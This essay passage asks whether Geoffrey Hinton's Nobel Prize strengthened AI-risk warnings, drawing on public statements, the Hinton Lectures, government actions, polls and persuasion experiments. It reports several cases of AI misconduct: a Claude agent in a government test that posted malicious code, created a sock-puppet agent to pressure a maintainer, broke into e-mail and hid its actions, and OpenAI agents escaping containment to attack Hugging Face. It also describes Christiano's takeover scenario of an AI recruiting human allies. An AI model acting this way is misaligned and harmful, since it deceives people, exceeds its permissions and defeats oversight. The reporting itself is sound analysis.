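Two of their other examples were autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hinton had said at the round table in Stockholm that countries would find it very hard to cooperate on either. The organisers replied to such doubts by pointing out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already adopted the principle against mass surveillance. But Hinton had said in his banquet speech that authoritarian governments were already using AI for it. Governments evidently find it easier to accept a principle than to follow it, so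 the signatories had good reason to ask for enforcement.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a more drastic appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

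The superintelligence statement's first condition, a broad scientific consensus on safety, gives scientists unusual power. The signatories of the red lines call wanted governments to set limits, with scientists as advisers. Under the statement, a ban would last as long as scientists disagreed about safety, and Hinton and LeCun have disagreed for years. The statement does not define a broad consensus or specify who would decide that one existed. Prominent dissenters would therefore matter a great deal, and those with a Nobel Prize would be harder to ignore.

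Accounts differ on how many laureates signed. In Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, written for the launch, the number is five. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute's newsletter that month, has eight. Perhaps three signed in between, since the statement stayed open. The newsletter names Hinton but not Hopfield, which does not settle whether Hopfield was one of the eight. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed.)

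Only eight of the 65,000 signatories were laureates, but the institute put them at the top of its list of notable names. Transformer led instead with a duchess, a right-wing commentator and an adviser to the Pope, and mentioned the laureates in a later paragraph without naming any. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton in its headline but introduced him as an AI pioneer. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) called him both the "Godfather of AI" and the 2024 winner of the physics prize. In Canada, BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* cited his remarks on short-term profits in his Nobel speech.

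The speech thus gave a reporter a quotation ten months later, a modest effect of the prize. But Bloomberg's editors evidently thought readers would know who Hinton was without mention of the prize. In *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), a Canadian podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the host suggested that Hinton may be even better known for leaving Google and campaigning than for the work that won his awards.

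By 2026 people were citing "Nobel laureates" in support of quite different causes involving AI. In July a conference of Nobel peace laureates and other experts at the Vatican produced the Rome Declaration, which called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Clarke (2026) reported it for the Arms Control Association in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A reader who sees only that headline cannot tell whether the laureates won their prizes for AI research or for peace work.

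### Hinton's appearances since the prize

Hinton has continued to lecture, mostly in Canada. In summer 2025 he spoke in a large hall at his own university during Toronto Tech Week, then talked with Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, the questions included whether AI could outsmart people and how Canada could stay ahead in the global AI race. In January 2026 he gave a public lecture in Ontario, Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings*, about how people might coexist with superintelligent AI.

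In August 2025 he also travelled to Las Vegas, where he proposed giving AI maternal instincts, and in October 2026 to Tenerife for the Starmus science festival. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which relied on the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that in Tenerife he was less sure than before that such an instinct could last in systems able to change their own code. This doubt is fundamental because the plan fails if the protection wears off.

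In December 2024 Hinton expected the prize to make people take him more seriously. At a conference in New York in May 2026 he mostly joked about it. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton told the audience that for several days he had half expected to wake up and find the prize was a dream, and that he would give it up if Donald Trump's presidency turned out to be part of the same dream. Asked how he compared with Oppenheimer, he said, "Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics."

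Hinton's serious remarks suggest that he does not think people have listened enough. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), a journalist at Britain's Channel 4 News, in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with it. Kennedy did take him seriously, asking why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to understanding how AI works. She mentioned the Nobel, but the reason she gave for listening was his life's work, which he could equally have cited before he won the prize in October 2024.

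In the same interview Hinton said it was good that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was at least warning people about AI. He was not convinced by its argument that it should carry on anyway because China might otherwise get there first. In May 2023 he had himself said that a pause would never happen because of China. That was a prediction, so it is compatible with his later view of what companies ought to do. But his emphasis has clearly changed, and Kennedy places him in the camp that wants to quickly slow AI down.

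Hinton has become gloomier about whether AI was worth inventing. On 8 October 2024 he expected much of its influence to be wonderful. In a 2026 *Guardian* interview, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026), he said people might turn out to have been better off never developing it. He also warned of a large incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Unlike most of his warnings, this one has a date, so it can be checked at the end of 2027.

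### The Hinton Lectures

The yearly Hinton Lectures in Toronto, first held in the autumn of 2024, are the closest thing to a permanent platform for Hinton's warnings. Rickwood (2024), in *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight*, wrote that they drew attention to the "Nobel Prize-winning 'godfather of AI' himself" as well as to the technology. Public lecture series take months to arrange, so the organisers had presumably planned this one before the Academy made its choice, but the prize was excellent publicity for it.

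Owain Evans, the lecturer in November 2025, described how advanced AI systems can deceive people and sabotage their work. Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™* shows a packed theatre and calls Hinton a Nobel Prize laureate in its first sentence. In AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the organisers again advertised him as the host and a laureate for the third edition, on 9 to 11 November 2026. The insurer Manulife and the telephone company Telus, both large Canadian companies, sponsored the event.

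That year's lecturer was Paul Christiano, who did much to develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He also saw a meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months.

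Christiano's much higher figure measures something different from Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton's is the chance of human extinction within 30 years, whereas a takeover in Christiano's sense might leave most people alive. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many would die during the transition or soon afterwards. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", goes further. If the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent and the chance that it kills most people is 60 per cent, the chance of both is 30 per cent, which is appalling but not probable. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That can be true at 30 per cent, because deaths in old age are spread over many diseases.

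Hinton had an example of the behaviour he feared, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Shivaune Field of Forbes Australia reports his account in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). The testers gave a Claude agent a challenge, and to complete it the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's e-mail and tried to hide what it had done. In 2024, when Hinton imagined AI systems that would "brush us aside" to reach their goals, he had almost no examples. This incident gives people who doubted him then a better reason to reconsider than the prize does.

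On the second evening, Christiano said that an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and set people against one another, and that ordinary people would not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Gibbs (2026) reported this for Newsweek in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If he is right, a government would need the public's trust well before such a crisis. Trusted scientists might help it explain what was happening, and that would be a more practical use of a laureate's reputation than signing another statement.

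The lectures were presented to the public partly through Hinton's Nobel title. Gibbs describes the series as "hosted by Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton" and also notes that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Shivaune Field calls Hinton the "godfather of AI" and mentions the Nobel only in the caption of a photograph from the banquet. She calls the 2026 lectures the first, while Wells, a Canadian political journalist, calls them the second, which suggests that the earlier editions made little impression on either writer. Wells found it hard to believe what he was writing and said that the two experts had made the danger feel "more real and urgent". He had already been reading about AI's rapid progress and its risks, including Anthropic's warnings to investors.

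### An attack on Hinton's authority

As warnings about AI moved closer to government policy, Hinton's critics became blunter. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a *New York Times* podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as adding, "Enough predictions." Hinton was wrong about radiologists, but he also spent decades predicting that neural networks would work, and much of Nvidia's value comes from selling the chips used to train them.

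Huang had a stronger case when he said that Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science", since Hinton has never derived it from anything. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing out a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. His reply shows that an unlikely disaster can be worth avoiding, but it does not explain where the 10 per cent comes from. The risk of a bus crash can be calculated from past crashes, and a passenger who stays at home gives up very little, whereas going without advanced AI might mean giving up a great deal.

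The *Guardian* published Hinton's answer on 13 October. The same day, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 researchers in asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record every containment failure. This request is narrower than a ban on superintelligence and much easier to check, because an AI either gets out of its test environment or does not. Reuters gave the number of signatories in its headline, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). BetaKit also named Hinton and Bengio in its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), and linked the letter to several recent cybersecurity incidents. Constantin likewise mentions the agents that escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked the company Hugging Face. These incidents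 explain the letter's timing, two years after the prize and a few months after the attack.

### What governments did

Many of the politicians who signed these appeals had already left office. The red lines organisers advertised nine former heads of state or ministers, and the Future of Life Institute listed seven former members of the US Congress. Serving politicians also signed, including Scott Wiener, a California state senator, who is on the red lines list. But Wiener's interest in AI safety predated the laureates' prize, since he wrote the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, a few days before they won.

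In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed a later bill, which requires AI companies to publish their safety procedures, protects whistleblowers and creates a way to report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute reported the law in the same newsletter as its own statement on superintelligence, but did not suggest that Hinton or any other signatory had helped bring the law about, although a campaign group has good reason to claim such a success. Another of the new laws, which requires chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide, addresses a danger that neither laureate had stressed.

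The White House was openly hostile to warnings about AI risk at the time. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, its chief science official, had dismissed the "existential risk" from AI, and that David Sacks, its adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Sacks's charge is easier to make against a company, which might profit from rules that burden its rivals, than against a retired professor. The podcast host who interviewed Hinton that October said his warnings were becoming more dire while most governments, including Canada's, seemed reluctant to hinder the industry.

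A year later the politics had changed, although President Trump still disagreed with Hinton. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

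In October 2024, Hinton asked for governments to force companies to put far more resources into safety and to provide researchers with computing facilities. The accord relies on companies' consent, and it involves outside auditors rather than researchers with their own computers. One of the six companies is Nvidia, whose chief executive had just told the public to ignore Hinton's predictions. A company can evidently accept outside auditors without accepting Hinton's claims about extinction, so the accord is poor evidence that he persuaded its signatories.

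The heads of AI companies did call for a slowdown that September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the appeal, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Of the four, only Hassabis is a laureate, and he and Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk more than a year before the prize, as Musk had the pause letter. Anthropic had also been worried for months about AI systems that improve themselves. The Future of Life Institute responded to the company's warning about this in June. In late September, after heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models, the institute urged pressure on companies to limit the practice. Self-improvement and the escaped agents are more direct explanations for the timing of these appeals than a prize from two years earlier.

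Hinton has not tried to win over Trump either. In the October interview he called the president "a corrupt, senile felon" and said that Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI. Trump's supporters are unlikely to defer to a professor who talks like this, even one with a Nobel Prize. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest advisers, also signed the superintelligence statement, and his signature probably influences them more than Hinton's.

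## What polls and experiments show about the effect on public belief

The prize put the laureates in the news, so more people may have heard warnings that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. People may also have been more willing to believe those warnings when they came from a Nobel laureate. An opinion poll can only measure the two effects together, and only if they are large enough to distinguish from the effects of other events. An experiment can isolate the effect of the Nobel title by presenting the same warning with and without it.

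### The YouGov question on human extinction

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date of the pause letter, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The table gives the results of six surveys that used this wording.

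| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Last of three questions |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | One-day poll |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 39% | Long survey about AI |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | Long survey about AI |
| March 2025 | 37% | Long survey about AI |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | Long survey about AI |

Concern was therefore lower eight weeks after the prize announcement than in any earlier poll in the table. By June 2025 it had returned to its November 2023 level. A later YouGov survey found 41 per cent concerned, but this result is not directly comparable because the question asked whether "a technology" would end the human race and did not name AI.

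If the prize had made many people believe the warnings, the figure for late 2024 should have gone up. Someone who compares it only with the figure from a year earlier might even conclude that the prize backfired. The difference between those two polls is large enough to test. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 people in November 2023, and YouGov surveyed 1,110 in late 2024. The standard error of the difference is the typical amount by which it would vary through chance alone if YouGov could repeat both polls many times. For simple random samples it is

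√(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,989 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,110) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The fall of 7 points is nearly four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

YouGov draws its samples from people who have volunteered to take surveys, then gives some answers more weight than others to match the population. This makes the results less precise than those from a simple random sample. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the late 2024 survey, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.9 points. If the standard error of the difference is also a third larger, it is 2.4 points. The fall is still almost three times that, so concern as YouGov measured it very probably did go down.

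Most of the fall came before the prize. In March 2024, seven months before the announcement, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put concern at 39 per cent. Concern fell only 3 more points over the period that includes the prize. The standard error of that difference is at least 2.1 points, so the drop may well be due to chance.

The earlier part of the fall may have come from a change in format. In November 2023, 11 per cent of people chose none of the four levels of concern. In March 2024, 16 per cent said they were not sure. Among those who did choose a level, the share who were concerned barely changed, from 48 per cent in November to 47 per cent in March. The 2023 polls were short and covered all adults, while the 2024 surveys were much longer and covered adult citizens. In March 2024 the extinction question came last in a list of 19, after questions about whether AI was making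 life easier and what it had done for health care. Those earlier questions may have affected people's answers.

Other news could have affected the answers even if identical surveys had been run just before and just after the announcement. The United States held a presidential election between the announcement and the late 2024 survey. The share of people using AI at least occasionally had also risen by then, from 51 per cent in March to 59 per cent. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative fell from 42 per cent in March to 34 per cent in December. It then rose to 47 per cent by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Concern about extinction also fell and then rose over this period, so answers to that question may partly reflect how people feel about AI as a whole.

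The prize may have both strengthened and weakened public belief in AI risk. The laureates gave warnings, but the prize also honoured AI as a great scientific achievement, as did the chemistry prize the next day. Nobody knows what the December figure would have been without either award, and it might have been even lower.

A real effect could also be too small for such polls to detect. Suppose that one in ten American adults heard a warning from Hinton or Hopfield because of the prize, and that the warning made one in ten of them concerned about extinction. That would be more than two million people, but the share of adults who are concerned would rise by only 1 percentage point. A pollster would need to survey about 19,000 people before the prize and another 19,000 after it to distinguish that rise from chance. YouGov had a sample of that size in April 2023 but not in 2024.

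### Two surveys with better timing

The research organisation Rethink Priorities happened to survey Americans before and after the prize. It ran the first wave of its Pulse survey from July to September 2024 and the second, with about 5,600 people, from February to April 2025. Both waves included the same question about how much people worried about AI's effects on their lives and society.

Worry barely changed in the months around the prize, though it had grown noticeably since April 2023. Between the two waves, the share of people who worried "only a little bit" fell from 41 to 37 per cent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27 to 29 per cent. Rethink Priorities also calculated the chance that a person picked at random from the later wave would be more worried than one picked from the earlier wave. It was 51 per cent, where 50 would mean no change. When the later wave was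 compared with April 2023, the figure was 59 per cent. About half the people in each wave also rated their agreement with a statement that AI poses significant danger, and the average was essentially the same both times.

This is better evidence than the YouGov series because its questions, method and timing relative to the prize leave less room for other explanations. It still has no comparison group of people who never heard about the prize, and other events that winter could have caused a small rise in worry.

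The Pew Research Center, which recruits people by drawing home addresses at random, asks them whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed close to that level, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. The 2024 figure comes from a survey of 5,410 adults conducted from 12 to 18 August, eight weeks before the prize (Pew Research Center, 2025).

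The jump came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, around the time Hinton left Google, and ended before he won the Nobel Prize. Pew's question is about daily life, so a person could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. But if the prize had caused widespread alarm about AI, some of it would probably have appeared in Pew's results.

### How much depends on the question

In the same week of mid-August 2025, two pollsters asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity and got very different results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 58 per cent said AI could put the future of humanity at risk, according to Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,128 people chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI were chosen by 16 per cent, compared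 with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 34 per cent for climate change.

Both figures can be right, because many people will agree that AI could be a danger and still think nuclear war is much more likely to end humanity. But a campaigner can quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, and anyone who compares answers to differently worded questions from before and after the prize can find almost any trend. The list question is a better guide to change because YouGov has repeated it. About 17 per cent chose AI in 2023, so the share hardly changed over the two years that included the prize.

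The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. The organisation surveys about 300 Americans at a time, asking them to name three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counts everyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026.

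This is the only series in which a rise coincides with the prize, and publicity is more likely to affect what comes to mind than what people believe, so the prize may have contributed. However, the rise from 15 to 24 per cent took twenty months, during which Hinton also joined the calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence, and many other people warned about AI. The rise sped up in 2026, which the Observatory thinks may be due to rapid progress in AI and that summer's incidents with runaway agents. The samples are small and come from an online panel of paid participants, and the Observatory itself does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful as an absolute number.

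People can also believe a warning without caring much about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument carried out around the beginning of June. In the poll, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction therefore named AI, hardly more than among voters in general. Even if the prize had persuaded millions of people, it might have put very little pressure on politicians.

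### A scientist or a journalist

Polls cannot separate the effect of Hinton's title as a Nobel laureate from the effect of his arguments, but an experiment can. Researchers write one message, change only its stated source, and show each version to a randomly chosen group. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the source and is called a messenger effect.

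*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the AI experiment that comes closest to this question. It tested messages about AI's effects on the environment, not about extinction or loss of control. The economists recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept 2,142 after removing those who rushed or were not paying attention.

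Four groups each read a short text and a fifth read nothing. Two positive texts described how AI could save energy in buildings. Two negative texts warned, for example, that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. In each pair, one text cited a scientist or a study and the other cited a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved the rating.

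| Text | Cited a scientist | Cited the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text made a difference of about 50 points, compared with 2 points at most for its source. If anything, the journalist did slightly better. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about policy, future use of AI and household appliances, and found that the source mattered for only one of the many outcomes. Scientists were slightly better at making people want a refrigerator with AI, but with so many outcomes, one such result is likely to occur by chance. They also cite an earlier study by Hafner, Elmes and Read, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness had similar influence on people's choice of home heating.

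These results are a reason to doubt that a laureate's title has much effect on belief, but they are not conclusive. The scientist in the experiment was unnamed, was not pictured and had no prize. The news version reported the same research, so its readers may have trusted the scientists behind it too. Both texts also contained many figures, which gave readers something besides the source on which to base their judgment. A warning that AI might take control of people has no comparable figures, at least in a headline, and readers who cannot judge a claim for themselves have more reason to consider who is making it. The experiment was also designed to detect differences as small as about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effect of a title might be smaller.

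People who read the negative texts also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, which is closer to the subject of Hinton's warnings. Their pessimism rose by 10.5 points, although the texts were only about energy, and it rose whether the source was a scientist or the news. A warning about one danger can evidently make people more worried about other dangers.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes tests in which American and Dutch participants answered questions before and after they saw a news article or video about extinction risk from AI. In tests of this kind, a CNBC article mostly about Stephen Hawking, a famous physicist who had warned about AI, had unremarkable effects compared with other news items. The items differed in much more than the person they featured, so this only weakly suggests that fame alone does not persuade people.

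### Whether warnings of extinction persuade anyone

If the message matters more than the messenger, the effect of the prize depends mostly on how persuasive the warning is. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested such warnings in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination.

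The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people considerably more in any case. This gives Hinton some support against critics like Emily Bender, who say that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI is already doing. The experiments also suggest that the alarming headlines of October 2024 made their readers somewhat more concerned, at least for a while. But people pay more attention to several headlines in a survey than to one they scroll past on a phone, and online experiments usually measure opinions within minutes.

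A message can raise concern and still be less persuasive than other messages. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

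Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and were worst or second-worst in most groups, though they came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages that described a concrete risk also did better than appeals to consensus, which is discouraging for campaigners who rely on long lists of eminent signatories.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which are concerned with AI's effects on society, and for the communications firm Blue State. They name no other funder. They wanted to show that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, and they chose the messages, so a skilled writer might have written a better one about extinction. Their method also only ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place may still persuade people, but fewer than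 the others do.

They also looked at Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025, which stayed very low throughout. The two peaks they single out came in late May 2023, with the statement on extinction risk that Hinton signed, and in August 2025, when the press was covering a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Neither peak was close in time to the prize. People can hear a warning without searching for it, but a warning that had impressed many people in October 2024 would probably have led more of them to search.

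The warning is much more persuasive to people who come to hear it at length. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

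About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but only because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide and the middle person moved up by one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

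Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. The AI researchers in Field's survey had hardly changed their opinions either. The prize presumably spread Hinton's warning most among people who had not followed the debate, who are also the most open to persuasion. However, the newcomers at Harvard had heard an hour of argument, while most people who read about the prize saw only a sentence or two.

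The Harvard study has obvious weaknesses. It measured how persuasive a talk by Soares was, and Soares was one of its two authors. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and listeners may have wanted to give the answers he hoped for. The study had no comparison group that heard something else. It has no funding statement. Harvard's Division of Science and its library hosted the talk with the Harvard Book Store, an independent shop. The audience moved towards Soares's view even though he has no Nobel Prize.

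### When an incident replaced the famous names

The research firm Engagious came close to testing authority against evidence, more or less by accident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

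The script for the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran companies building AI, as evidence that catastrophe was a serious possibility. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details came out about the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

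Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no numbers for the effect. Some of the improvement may also have come from other changes the firm made to the script between rounds, including replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The document names no sponsor, but the firm was looking for the best way to argue for safety rules.

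The three men are also poor proxies for Hinton, who has no product to promote, though his insults to Trump may also put conservatives off. The finding about the attack is consistent with what Brodeur and colleagues found about content and source. It also suggests that the lack of real examples made it harder for Hinton to persuade people in 2024.

Participants supported the six safety policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reporting and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. People who did not believe Hinton's warning might therefore still have supported his October 2024 request for governments to force companies to spend more on safety.

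### Trust in AI researchers

A title such as Nobel laureate can help persuade people only if they trust the kind of person who holds it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the results and presumably commissioned the survey. It released its call to ban superintelligence that same October, so it had a stake in public opinion.

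When the firm asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, the most popular answers included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One person in five trusted nobody. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop very advanced AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of the companies that build it.

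As an emeritus professor, Hinton belonged to one of the most trusted groups before he won the Nobel, so the prize could add less to public trust in him than it could for a company executive. People also trust independent technology journalists, which makes it less surprising that a scientist and a journalist did equally well in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues.

Trust varied with how much people knew about what AI can already do, which Bryson Gillette tested. The quarter of adults who knew most favoured university researchers, but 26 per cent of them trusted no one. The 15 per cent who knew least trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and AI company staff about equally. A Nobel Prize might help this group tell experts apart, since many people who know nothing about AI still know it is a great honour. It might also give the same authority to Demis Hassabis, who won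 a Nobel Prize and runs an AI company.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changed only whether the source of a warning about AI was identified as a Nobel laureate. A simple version would have one group read a few sentences by "Geoffrey Hinton, winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics" and another read the same sentences by "Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist". A third group could read them without any name, to separate the effect of his title from the effect of his fame. All three would then answer YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

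If about 40 per cent of people are concerned to begin with, two groups of 1,500 would be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points four times out of five. Brodeur and colleagues offered each participant 75 cents, and at that rate paying both groups would cost $2,250. Researchers could repeat the experiment with Hopfield, for whom the title might matter more because most people don't know his name. They could also compare liberals with conservatives, in case the title persuades one side and puts off the other.

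Even a well-run experiment of this kind would measure only credibility, not how many people heard a warning because the prize put it in the news. To measure that, a pollster would have had to ask Americans in both September and November 2024 whether they had heard that leading scientists feared losing control of AI.
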